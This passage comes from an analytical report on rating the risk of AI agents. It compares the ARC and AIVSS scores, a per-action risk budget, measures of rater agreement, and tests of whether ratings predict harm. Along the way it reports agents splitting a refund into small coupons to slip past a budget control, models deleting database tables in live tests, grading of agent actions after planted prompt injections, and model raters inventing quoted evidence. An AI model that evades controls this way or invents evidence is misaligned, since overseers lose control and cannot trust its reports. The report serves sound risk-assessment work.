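The rule is very strict, however. Twelve dimensions with three scores each allow 531,441 combinations. Before accounting for the autonomy level, the rule rates one of these low risk, 4,095 medium and the remaining 99.2% high. Real systems aren't spread evenly over the combinations, but the rule also rates four of the seven illustrative profiles high, three medium and none low.

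Long-term memory alone puts a system in ARC's high-risk tier, because ARC gives it a 3 for persistence. If the agent in version A starts to remember which wording each customer responded to, the system moves to the high tier even though a clerk still reads and sends every letter. ARC's example controls for that tier are third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and the system may also need board approval. Memory can matter, since a stored error or malicious instruction may affect later work, but it doesn't let an agent change anything outside itself.

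Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that ARC is too restrictive. They mention voice technology that Britain's health service introduced despite its high-risk features, and say it greatly improved efficiency. They answer that low scores elsewhere shouldn't offset a single serious hazard, and that flagging hazards early gives developers time to add safeguards. This is a good argument for using the highest score, but it doesn't justify giving long-term memory the same score as an irreversible action.

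The table applies ARC to the invoice work, on the assumption that the customers are businesses.

| Dimension | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Action authority | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| System reach | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blast radius (how many people a failure affects) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | 3 |
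| Reversibility | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk (harm that accumulates) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ways for data to leave | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.92 | 2.67 |
| Autonomy level | L1 | L4 | L5 |
| Tier | Medium | High | High |

Version B is high risk because its letters reach the public and nobody can take them back. For the same reason, rewriting version C's instruction wouldn't lower its tier, so the company can't use ARC to show that the rewrite made the task safer. The manager also can't use ARC to choose between versions B and C, although under ARC the company should look closely at both.

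The score on one dimension could put all three versions in the same tier. If some customers are private individuals, a rater might class their debts as regulated data and score data sensitivity 3, which would make even version A high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters may interpret the dimensions differently. They give their example transaction agent, which can make purchases and payments, a 1 for action authority, although their rubric assigns 3 to full authority to execute transactions. A score of 3 would move that agent from medium to high risk.

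### AIVSS and the uplift for agents

OWASP designed AIVSS for flaws in software. It starts from the flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard measure of severity from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for the agent's powers:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up the scores for ten characteristics of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

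Suppose the company's ledger software has a flaw with a base score of 6.0, and someone has published a way to exploit it. Version C's agent might score 1 each for autonomy, control through natural language, unpredictability and long-term memory, and 0.5 each for tools, use of context and opacity, for a total of 5.5. Version A's agent might score 0.5 on each of four factors, for a total of 2.

| Case | Calculation | Score | Severity |
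|---|---|---|---|
| Version C | 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 8.134 | 8.1 | High |
| Version A | 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.20 × 0.97 = 6.776 | 6.8 | Medium |
| Version C with strong safeguards | 8.134 × 0.67 = 5.4498 | 5.4 | Medium |

The last score is lower than the flaw's base score of 6.0, even though OWASP describes the base as the "baseline risk floor". The mitigation factor reduces the base as well as the uplift. If it reduced only the uplift, the score would be 6.0 + 2.134 × 0.67 = 7.4, which is still high. With strong safeguards, no flaw can score above 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so even the worst flaw is rated medium. OWASP describes the value 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their safeguards work.

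OWASP also warns that its scores are ordinal. It tells users not to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are critical. But its formula adds ten ordinal ratings, so full control of high-authority tools counts as much as long-term memory. The results also bunch together in OWASP's ten worked examples, where the base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, but three of the final scores are high and seven are critical.

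A scheme can also skip the total and go straight to a decision. OWASP is working on decision trees to use alongside the scores, and a version of AIVSS from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, has four possible outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. Each outcome indicates how soon a security team should act.

AIVSS doesn't apply directly to the three invoice versions, because it scores flaws, and they are tasks. If the ledger software has no flaws, there is no base score to enter, yet version C's agent can still change due dates with the access the company gave it. Entering a base score of 0 would reduce the formula to 0.97 times the factor sum, which repeats the unsafe addition of ordinal ratings. The company's security team could still use AIVSS to decide which flaws to repair first.

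### A price for each action

Numbers can safely be added when they are amounts of money, since two losses of $300 equal one of $600. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) uses this to control agents while they work. The company gives the agent a risk budget, and software handles each proposed action in three steps.

1. It sorts the action into one of seven classes, estimates how much more it might cost than a safe alternative, and adds a margin. The result is the action's reserve.
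2. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it. Otherwise it takes the safe alternative. For a change to a record, that means listing the change without making it, and for a large payment it means drafting the payment for a person to approve.
3. Just before the action, it checks that nothing relevant has changed since the estimate.

The software deducts the full reserve even if nothing goes wrong. If the chances of each loss exceeding its reserve add up to no more than 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that total losses never exceed total reserves. This guarantee depends on good estimates, which are hard to make for a new task.

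Chen tested the method in four settings. The budget needed to release half of the agent's authority, with actions weighted by seriousness, ranged from 289 units in a simulated refund department to 6,457 in a database where agents could delete whole tables. Because budgets can differ 22-fold, one company can't simply copy another's.

Chen also let three models work on two live database tasks. With a budget of 500, the software prevented all losses in 30 runs, because deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,359. With a budget of 6,500, which was enough to cover that reserve, two of the models deleted a table in all five of their runs on one task, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

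Agents can also get around the price by splitting an action. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten coupons worth $50 each needed no reserve, because each was small enough for automatic approval. Chen's remedy is to add up everything a customer receives within a set period and calculate

reserve = 1.5 × (total − $50),

with no reserve for totals up to $50. Ten coupons then need 1.5 × $450 = 675, the same as the refund. The software also has to price all ten before it issues any. If it priced them one at a time, the first would be free and each later one would use 75 of the budget, so seven coupons worth $350 would get through.

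Version B has a similar gap, since its $500 limit applies to each extension. Chen's remedy wouldn't close the gap, because it adds up amounts per customer and the company has thousands of invoices. The company would need a budget for the whole backlog.

The evidence for the method is preliminary. The refund department is a simulation with five situations and invented losses, and the live test is a small pilot. The method requires no reserve for reading data, and Chen leaves the cost of privacy breaches to future work, so it could miss the harm when an agent looks up one customer's balance and sends it to another.

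A budget can limit the combined cost of an agent's actions, which a tier can't, even if its figures are rough. Suppose the company reserves $5 for each reminder and $300 for each referral, and gives version C's agent $1,000 a day. A hundred reminders and one referral use $800. A second referral doesn't fit in the remaining $200, so it goes to a manager. The company should block the agent from moving due dates whatever the budget, because each move costs almost nothing directly and would get a tiny reserve, but enough of them would make the quarter's result meaningless.

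## Testing whether different raters agree

Suppose two managers separately sort the company's tasks into those that need approval and those that don't, and they agree on 70% of them. If each manager puts half the tasks in each class, they would agree on about 50% by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

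Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree by chance, given how often each uses each class. Here κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. As with the Fleiss' kappa that Stein reported, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

In its basic form, kappa treats low against high as no worse than low against medium. Krippendorff's alpha can give larger gaps more weight, and it also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings:

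α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose two managers rate the same 20 tasks, each rating 7 as low, 6 as medium and 7 as high, and they agree on 16. With these counts, alpha for an ordinal scale treats a one-step gap as 1 and a two-step gap as 4. The expected disagreement is the average gap across all pairs of the 40 ratings, which is 1.44.

| The four tasks on which they disagree | Kappa | Alpha |
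|---|---|---|
| All one step apart | 0.70 | 1 − 0.2/1.44 = 0.86 |
| All low against high | 0.70 | 1 − 0.8/1.44 = 0.44 |

The second row is much worse for the company, because one manager would give the task the lightest safeguards and the other would give it the strictest. Alpha is therefore the better choice for low, medium and high ratings, although a weighted version of kappa can also work for two raters.

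Many researchers call a kappa above 0.4 "moderate" and one above 0.6 "substantial", following a scale by Landis and Koch. Krippendorff wanted an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that the Landis and Koch labels have no special authority for AI, and proposes at least 0.70 for scoring risk and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system. These cut-offs are conventions, but a rating used to decide whether an agent may write to customers should meet the stricter ones.

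### When 99% agreement means nothing

In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. Suppose one rater labels such calls accurately and another answers "reversible" every time without looking. They agree on 99.2% of calls. The expected agreement is 0.992 × 1 + 0.008 × 0 = 0.992, so

κ = (0.992 − 0.992) / (1 − 0.992) = 0.

The second rater has missed every irreversible call, which are the ones the company most needs to find.

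Kappa can also be low when a class is rare, even if raters almost always agree. This may explain the low kappa for actions in Cihon and colleagues' study. In *AgentLens* (2026), five people and two language models labelled 200 steps that coding agents had taken. They agreed more than 99% of the time on which steps were "implementation", but only 8 steps belonged to that class, and kappa was 0.713. A company testing its raters should include plenty of irreversible actions and count how many each rater finds.

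### What happens when people rate tasks and AI systems

No published study appears to have tested whether independent raters agree when they use any of the eight frameworks compared earlier. Waghmare and Sufi planned an agreement test with three people but did not carry it out. Their review of the draft ratings, which matched in 75 of 148 cases, can't replace that test. For autonomy, the nearest evidence is Cihon and colleagues' reading of the code of ten applications. The other evidence comes from people rating something similar.

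Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, had 52 AI experts rate 844 work tasks, such as analysing credit data to decide how risky a loan is. At least two experts rated each task on two five-point scales, one for how far current AI could do the task and one for how much human involvement it would need. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.539 for automation capability and 0.511 for human involvement ("feasible human agency" in the paper). Both are below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

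Agreement might be even lower without the reviews that the researchers added to keep each task's ratings close together. But some of the disagreement may come from the task descriptions, which are about a sentence long and don't mention tools or approvals. Two experts may have imagined different set-ups, as two managers might if they read only "chase overdue invoices".

People without special training have the same difficulty with autonomy. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested four frameworks on 361 people recruited online, who made 1,831 classifications of real AI systems. The OECD describes one of the frameworks as an earlier version of its own classification. Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level, a measure that doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

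With the OECD version, 51% of ratings were consistent, but autonomy ratings were consistent for only one of seven systems. That system predicts drug interactions, and 76% of people rated its autonomy medium, while the experts rated it low. The best of the three shorter frameworks produced consistent impact ratings for five of eight systems and consistent autonomy ratings for two. Some of the impact ratings were probably easy to agree on, since few people would doubt that a missile defence system can kill.

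*Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) reports a similar result. Eight classifiers, some of them people and some language models, read descriptions of clinical trials. On average, 7.6 of the eight agreed on whether the AI served as a tool, but only 4.1 agreed on whether a human was "on the loop", which usually means supervising a system while it works. Three of the five categories with the lowest agreement concerned how people and the AI worked together.

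### Twenty years of practice with software flaws

AIVSS builds on the severity score CVSS, so any disagreement about a CVSS score carries over into AIVSS. Security specialists have used CVSS for much longer than anyone has rated AI agents. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common flaws. Of the score's eight parts, they concentrated on three that experts had said were difficult, so the results don't describe CVSS as a whole. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers.

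| Part of the score | What the rater decides | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the flaw affects anything beyond the faulty component's own security boundary | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| User Interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker has to take part | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Attack Vector | Whether the attack comes over a network or needs closer access | 0.21 to 0.75 |

Two of these resemble questions about agents. Scope is like asking how far an agent's effects reach, and User Interaction is like asking whether a person stands between the agent and those effects. The worst result for User Interaction came from a flaw that lets an attacker store harmful code on a web page, where it runs whenever somebody visits. 58% of the raters said, as the official examples do, that visiting the page counts as user interaction. Whether a clerk who presses "send" without reading counts as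 a check is much the same question.

Participants' ratings were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had scored before, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. Going by the counts for each flaw, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed.

Neither years of experience with CVSS nor attending the official training course made a difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily because it gave the low score that seemed right. A manager who already knows which tier a task should be in could also choose answers to produce that result. Most participants still found CVSS useful, and one wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring".

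### Experts who disagree for good reasons

*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) studied a different judgement, whether an "agent skill" is ready for release. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with code. Two experts scored 75 medical research skills from 0 to 100 and put each in one of four tiers. The intraclass correlation for the scores, which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between the skills, was 0.300 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.490). Weighted kappa for the tiers was 0.270. The experts chose the same tier for 28 skills and were at least two tiers apart on 19.

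Hou and colleagues think the experts would have agreed more if they had practised together and seen an example of each tier. Someone else replaced one of the experts for 30 skills, so the comparison isn't strictly between two people. Agreement varied widely between kinds of skill, which the average doesn't show. Someone had to settle a disagreement about only one of the 15 skills for designing studies, but about all 15 for academic writing.

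Practice won't remove every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health, and the pooled intraclass correlation was 0.269. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. On whether responses kept to proper boundaries and included ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than expected by chance. The experts had different views of what an AI should do for someone in distress, and each applied their own consistently.

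A company could run into the same problem with referrals to a collector if the sales manager and the finance manager disagree about what a lost customer is worth. If one rates the task low and the other high, averaging would give a medium rating that neither believes. It would be better to record both ratings with the reasons and let someone with the authority decide.

### A scale that a program can apply

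One way to avoid disagreement is to have people rate each tool once and leave the rest to a program. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) does this with the Action-Graded Severity Scale, which grades what an agent did after an attacker planted instructions in its data. For each of the ten tools that can change something in a test office, a table lists whether the change is reversible and whether it gives anyone new access. The program uses the call or the records to determine whether the effect reached another person. It then assigns the level of the worst action, or the top level for a chain of escalating actions.

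Owiredu-Ashley also gave three language models plain descriptions of 188 runs and asked them to rate the runs on the same scale. Alpha was 0.91 among the models and 0.92 with the program included. No human raters took part. The last column shows how the program graded the runs.

| Level | Worst outcome | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | 94 |
| L1 | A control blocked the harmful action | 0 |
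| L2 | A reversible action that affected only the user | 0 |
| L3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user | 11 |
| L4 | An effect on another party or on shared data | 79 |
| L5 | New access for someone | 1 |
| L6 | A chain of escalating actions | 3 |

The high alpha mostly reflects how well the models distinguished L0 from L4, since 173 of the 188 runs were at one of those two levels. It is almost no evidence of agreement about reversibility, because the scale separates reversible from irreversible actions at L2 and L3, and no run was at L2. The models also had the advantage of rating finished runs, as did the judges in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

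A program always gives the same answer to the same input, but that answer depends on who filled in the table. Owiredu-Ashley marks adding text to a file as irreversible because the test system's drive doesn't keep old versions. On a drive that keeps them, the same action would be reversible, so each company has to fill in its own table.

### Language models as raters

Models are cheap, don't get tired and can rate every task on a company's list. They can also be very consistent, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Caban gives the example of a program that checks whether an answer about the capital of France contains the word "Paris", and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

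Caban had three models from different developers answer questions about 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and compared their answers with his own. Alpha among the four raters was 0.834 on which agreement statistic a paper reported, but only 0.536 on whether the statistic suited the study, which takes judgement, and 0.371 on how the study had organised its raters. The models repeated their own answers to the first question in 95% to 100% of cases over five runs. They also had to quote the evidence for each answer, and 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper.

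Adding more models doesn't help when they share an error. All three of Owiredu-Ashley's models tended to grade too high, two of them noticeably, partly because they misclassified ordinary external messages as attacks. Anthropic's model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and a second model with the same tendency would have agreed with it. Caban recommends using judges from at least two developers, since models from one developer tend to agree with each other too much.

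When a model's rating differs from the reference rating, the reference may be wrong. Owiredu-Ashley reports that all three models rated every escalation chain L4 instead of L6. The scale's example of a chain is sending data out and then deleting the evidence. But the definition requires each step to be more severe than the last, and the scale rates sending data to an outsider L4 and deleting an email L3. The models may have applied the definition as written.

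A higher agreement coefficient should be interpreted carefully, as Hou and colleagues' automated audit, which relies partly on Claude, shows. The audit's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.449 with the experts' consensus, compared with 0.300 between the experts. But the consensus is easier to agree with than a single expert, because it is mostly an average of two experts' scores, which evens out some individual quirks. On the release tiers, the audit agreed with the consensus less well than the experts agreed with each other. A fair test would compare the audit with each expert separately.

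### What raises agreement and what it costs

Concrete descriptions of each level help raters agree. In Aiken's study, people were more consistent when they could consult a one-page summary of the levels. Aiken also recommends descriptive labels for autonomy, such as "action", "decision" and "perception", over "high", "medium" and "low". But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the framework with "high, medium, low" also had longer definitions and a fourth level. A framework with the equally vague "significant, some, minimal" but shorter definitions did nearly as well on autonomy as the one with descriptive labels.

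For the invoice work, the company could replace "medium directness" with "a person approves every extension above $500, and reminders go out without approval". But a fixed description can be wrong for some tasks, and then every rater makes the same mistake. For example, one rule in Hou and colleagues' audit marked down tidy paragraph structure and standard scientific hedging as signs of AI writing. The experts considered both good practice, and in that category the audit's scores tended to be lower where the experts' scores were higher.

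Raters also need the same assumptions about how the company will use the agent. Waghmare and Sufi traced some of the differences in their review to whether outsiders might see a change, who can reverse it, and whether to count a failure that is only possible. For the invoice work, a sheet could state that customers can see their due dates online and that only the finance team can restore an old one. Writing the sheet takes time, and the rating is valid only while the sheet remains accurate, because raters who rely on a wrong sheet will agree on the wrong answer.

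Raters can also disagree because they focus on different actions within the same task. One manager might rate version B's directness low because a clerk approves large extensions, while another rates it high because nobody approves the reminders. Rating the two actions separately removes this disagreement. But rating each of version C's six tools on six dimensions takes 36 ratings instead of 6, and someone still has to look for harmful combinations of tools.

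Discussing disagreements also helps raters agree, at least on the items they discuss. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people separately rated how demanding each question was on a scale from 0 to 5 or more, then met to discuss any ratings at least two points apart. Agreement between the ratings they settled on and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The index isn't comparable with kappa. The raters also wrote the paper, so newcomers with the same instructions might agree less. A company that holds such meetings should keep the first, separate ratings, because only those show whether the written instructions are clear.

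### Ranking the dimensions

Raters agree most when they can look up the answer. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers coded published reports on AI evaluations and reached alphas of 0.75 and 0.83, well above the agreement among Shao and colleagues' experts when they judged tasks. The ranking below is based on this idea, but it is tentative because the studies used different raters, items and coefficients.

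| Rank | Dimension | Evidence on agreement | Where raters are likely to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action channels | Kappa 0.7 in Stein's study for whether a tool reads, reasons or acts | How general a tool is (kappa 0.3); how far effects spread |
| 2 | Directness | Kappa 0.65 in Cihon and colleagues' study for human involvement, read from code | Whether a person's involvement amounts to a check |
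| 3 | Reversibility | Two annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed on 55.5% of phone actions | Who can undo the action, and who has already seen the effect |
| 4 | Autonomy level | Consistent for one of seven systems with the OECD version in Aiken's study | Which scale to use, and which part of the task |
| 5 | Evaluation delay | None | Which outcome matters enough to wait for |
| 6 | Underspecification | None | Which decisions the agent should leave to people |

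Reversibility ranks third, ahead of autonomy, because raters can check Waghmare and Sufi's conditions one at a time, while "autonomy" means different things on different scales. The two could easily change places. Autonomy would probably move up if raters worked from the agent's settings, since Cihon and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.67 when rating whether anything limits how long an agent keeps going.

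The last two places are guesses. Evaluation delay can partly be looked up, as with a 30-day payment term, but raters have to choose the outcome first. Underspecification is last because the count depends on what the person who set the task wants to decide. Such preferences vary a lot between people. Shao and colleagues also asked 1,500 workers how much they wanted AI to take over tasks in their jobs. After accounting for the workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between the tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation.

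The company can test its own raters by having two managers rate the same tasks separately and calculating alpha for each dimension. Even with 75 items, Hou and colleagues' confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 0.49, so a test on 20 tasks would reveal only severe problems. The managers will probably learn more from going through the tasks they disagreed on, rewriting the unclear levels and trying again with tasks they haven't discussed.

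## Testing whether the ratings predict harm

Suppose the invoice company rates all its agent tasks in January, puts the ratings away, and measures in December how much harm each task did. If the tasks with high ratings did more harm than the others, the ratings have some predictive validity. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any of the eight frameworks compared earlier. Anthropic's risk and autonomy scores are a model's ratings, not observed harms, and Waghmare and Sufi's guard was tested only on recorded attacks from benchmarks.

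### What a proper test needs

The company has to finalize the ratings before the work starts, because a manager who knows that a referral lost a good customer will remember the task as risky. It also has to decide in advance what counts as harm. For example, a letter with a wrong amount could count as soon as it goes out, or only if the customer overpays. The person who counts the harm should not see the ratings.

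The company also needs a record of the tasks that caused no harm. If nine of the year's ten harmful tasks had high ratings, but so did 90% of all tasks, assigning the same ratings at random would have identified the harmful tasks about as well.

Tasks with high ratings get extra safeguards, which can hide how well the ratings predict harm. Suppose 2% of letters about disputed invoices contain a harmful mistake, compared with 0.5% of ordinary reminders. The disputed letters have the higher rating, so a clerk checks them before they are sent and catches 90% of the mistakes. Harm then reaches customers in 0.2% of the disputed cases and 0.5% of the ordinary ones, and anyone who counts only complaints will conclude that the ratings were backwards. The company can correct for most of this by also counting the mistakes the clerk caught, although some of those would have done no harm. It could also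 randomly choose which letters in a middle tier the clerk checks. This gives a cleaner comparison but is acceptable only where mistakes are easy to put right.

Even a well-designed test needs a lot of tasks. If 2% of high-rated tasks and 1% of low-rated ones do harm, the formula used earlier to compare two letters gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

tasks in each group. Few companies have that many separate tasks, so several would have to pool their records. A clean record also proves less than it seems to. After n independent actions without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 4,000 harmless letters, that is about one in 1,300.

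Outsiders can't easily do the pooling themselves. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 does harm, and a rating flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the rest. For a million actions, the counts would be:

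| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,085 actions the rating flags, 90 (0.18%) are harmful. Flagging every harmful action would raise this share only to 0.20%, because there are far more harmless actions and 5% of them would still be flagged. Reducing that 5% to 0.5% would help more, but still only 1.8% of flagged actions would be harmful.

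Such a rating can still be useful. If a clerk's two-minute check costs $1, the company spends about $556 for each harmful action it finds, compared with $10,000 if the clerk checks everything. The checks pay for themselves if a harmful action costs the company more than $556 on average. They would not be worthwhile if the harm were a letter that costs $5 to apologize for, but they could be if it were an email that sends the whole ledger to a stranger.

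The calculation assumes that the clerk recognises a harmful letter. At 100 letters a day, the clerk would get about five flagged letters a day and a harmful one roughly every five months. Code reviewers became more approving with experience, so the clerk might well approve the harmful letter too.

Harm is easier to forecast for whole tasks than for single actions because it is less rare among them. If each of version B's 4,000 letters independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, the backlog has a 1 − 0.9999^4,000, or about 33%, chance of producing at least one harmful letter. Mistakes in a shared template aren't independent, though, and spoil either no letters or thousands.

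### How well severity scores forecast attacks

Security specialists can test forecasts against long records of which software flaws attackers used. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that their severity score, CVSS, describes a flaw's properties and doesn't estimate the chance of an attack within a given period. Testing CVSS as a forecast therefore shows how well a severity rating predicts likelihood. It is also tempting to use reversibility classes this way.

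*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) defines two useful measures for judging a rule that selects software flaws. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers later used, and coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the rule selected. EPSS itself is an alternative to CVSS that estimates the probability that a flaw will be attacked. The current version produces a new estimate each day, covering the next 30 days.

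*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared CVSS with three versions of EPSS, using scores from 1 December 2022. For each, it used the cut-off that best balanced efficiency and coverage.

| Rule | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.7 or more | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| EPSS version 1 | 43% | 31.1% |
| EPSS version 2 | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS version 3 | 78.5% | 67.8% |

The CVSS rule selected 13.7% of all flaws. It caught more of the attacked flaws than a random selection of that size, which would have caught about 13.7% of them, so a high score is somewhat informative. But more than nine in ten of the flaws it selected were not attacked. The first version of EPSS caught nearly as many attacked flaws while selecting only 2.9% of the total. The 2019 paper found a similar gap. To catch 14.9% of the attacked flaws, a company would have had to repair 432 flaws under CVSS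 and 61 under EPSS. Both papers introduce a version of EPSS, so neither comparison is independent.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) is less favourable to EPSS. It found that 275 (22.4%) of the exploited flaws it examined had no EPSS score before people knew about the attacks. In a set of 13 exploited flaws, CVSS scored 12 above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while EPSS rated most of them low.

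CVSS appeared to do better than EPSS on the 13 flaws, but the comparison has the problem described above. All 13 had been exploited, so it can't show how many harmless flaws also get a high score. A rule that rated every flaw severe would have got all 13 right. A low EPSS score isn't necessarily a mistake, since a 5% chance of attack is well above average when attacks are rare.

*Ties at the Top* is a good model for testing task ratings. It compares CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood at a given moment, gives both the same repair budget, and checks which flaws later enter KEV, a US government catalogue of exploited flaws, excluding those already listed at the start. One weakness is that the date a flaw is listed isn't the date attacks on it began. The invoice company would have the same problem with complaints, which can arrive weeks after the letter that caused them.

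EPSS's developers could improve it from version to version because they had data on attacks. Nobody has a comparable record of what agents did, including the actions that caused no harm.

### Messy tasks and agents' success

The closest thing to a test of task ratings for AI agents is in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers scored each task from 0 to 16 by counting how many of 16 "messiness" factors it had. They expected these factors, such as a novel situation, a limited resource that the agent can use up, and real-time coordination, to make real work harder.

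Agents did worse on messy tasks than their length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.251). If the relationship is linear, a task scoring 8 would have a success rate about 40 percentage points below that of an equally long task scoring 3.

This is encouraging for rating tasks from their properties, since even a crude count of yes-or-no answers carried some information. But an agent's failure doesn't show whether it did harm. An agent that fails to cut overdue debt may have done nothing, or it may have referred 50 good customers to a collector. The average score was also only 3.2, and no task scored above 8, so the study didn't cover the upper half of the scale, where Version C could easily belong given its customers, phone calls and limited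 time.

A given rating may also come to mean something different as agents improve, even if the ratings still rank tasks in the same order. Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success rate on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier half. Agents may now routinely complete tasks with a score that once meant the task was beyond their ability.

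More complexity doesn't always mean more harm, either. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found no steady relationship between the complexity of harmful tasks and how often agents refused them. Some agents looked safer on complex tasks only because they couldn't carry them out. IMDA lists task complexity among the factors that raise the likelihood of harm, which may be right for accidents. When people misuse a weak agent, its incompetence gives some protection, which a more capable model would remove.

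### What happens when automation fails

Human factors researchers have tested a measure similar to an autonomy rating. They rank systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage. The "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, predicts that more automation improves results while the machine works but worsens them when it fails.

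Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which supported the prediction. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. The average rank correlation with degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

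The trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, though this figure seems to come from only two experiments. In the invoice example, the boundary separates an agent that estimates who will pay from one that decides whom to refer. If version C's agent breaks down in August, the staff will have to take over decisions they haven't made since June.

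Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four tested professionals on tasks close to their own work. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine flying, while the experiment with air traffic controllers found no clear effect on any of its measures.

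Jamieson and Skraaning then ran the test they thought was missing. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), licensed crews followed procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Their awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and the expected drop in performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the automation helping the crews kept working, and working automation may well help people handle a broken valve. They added that the study didn't measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, too few to rule out an effect. The crews' ratings also suggested that they felt less involved when more was automated. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?*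 (2020).

The point about the valve seems convincing, but accepting it leaves very little evidence on either side from professionals in complex work. The experiments give a rater some reason to expect that a high autonomy level makes failures harder to recover from, but not that it makes them more frequent, because the researchers chose when the automation would fail. The researchers also measured task performance, which is only a stand-in for harm.

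### Perrow's theory and the refineries

The organisational theorist Charles Perrow proposed a rating of whole industries after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his theory, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents. Complexity lets small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone can step in.

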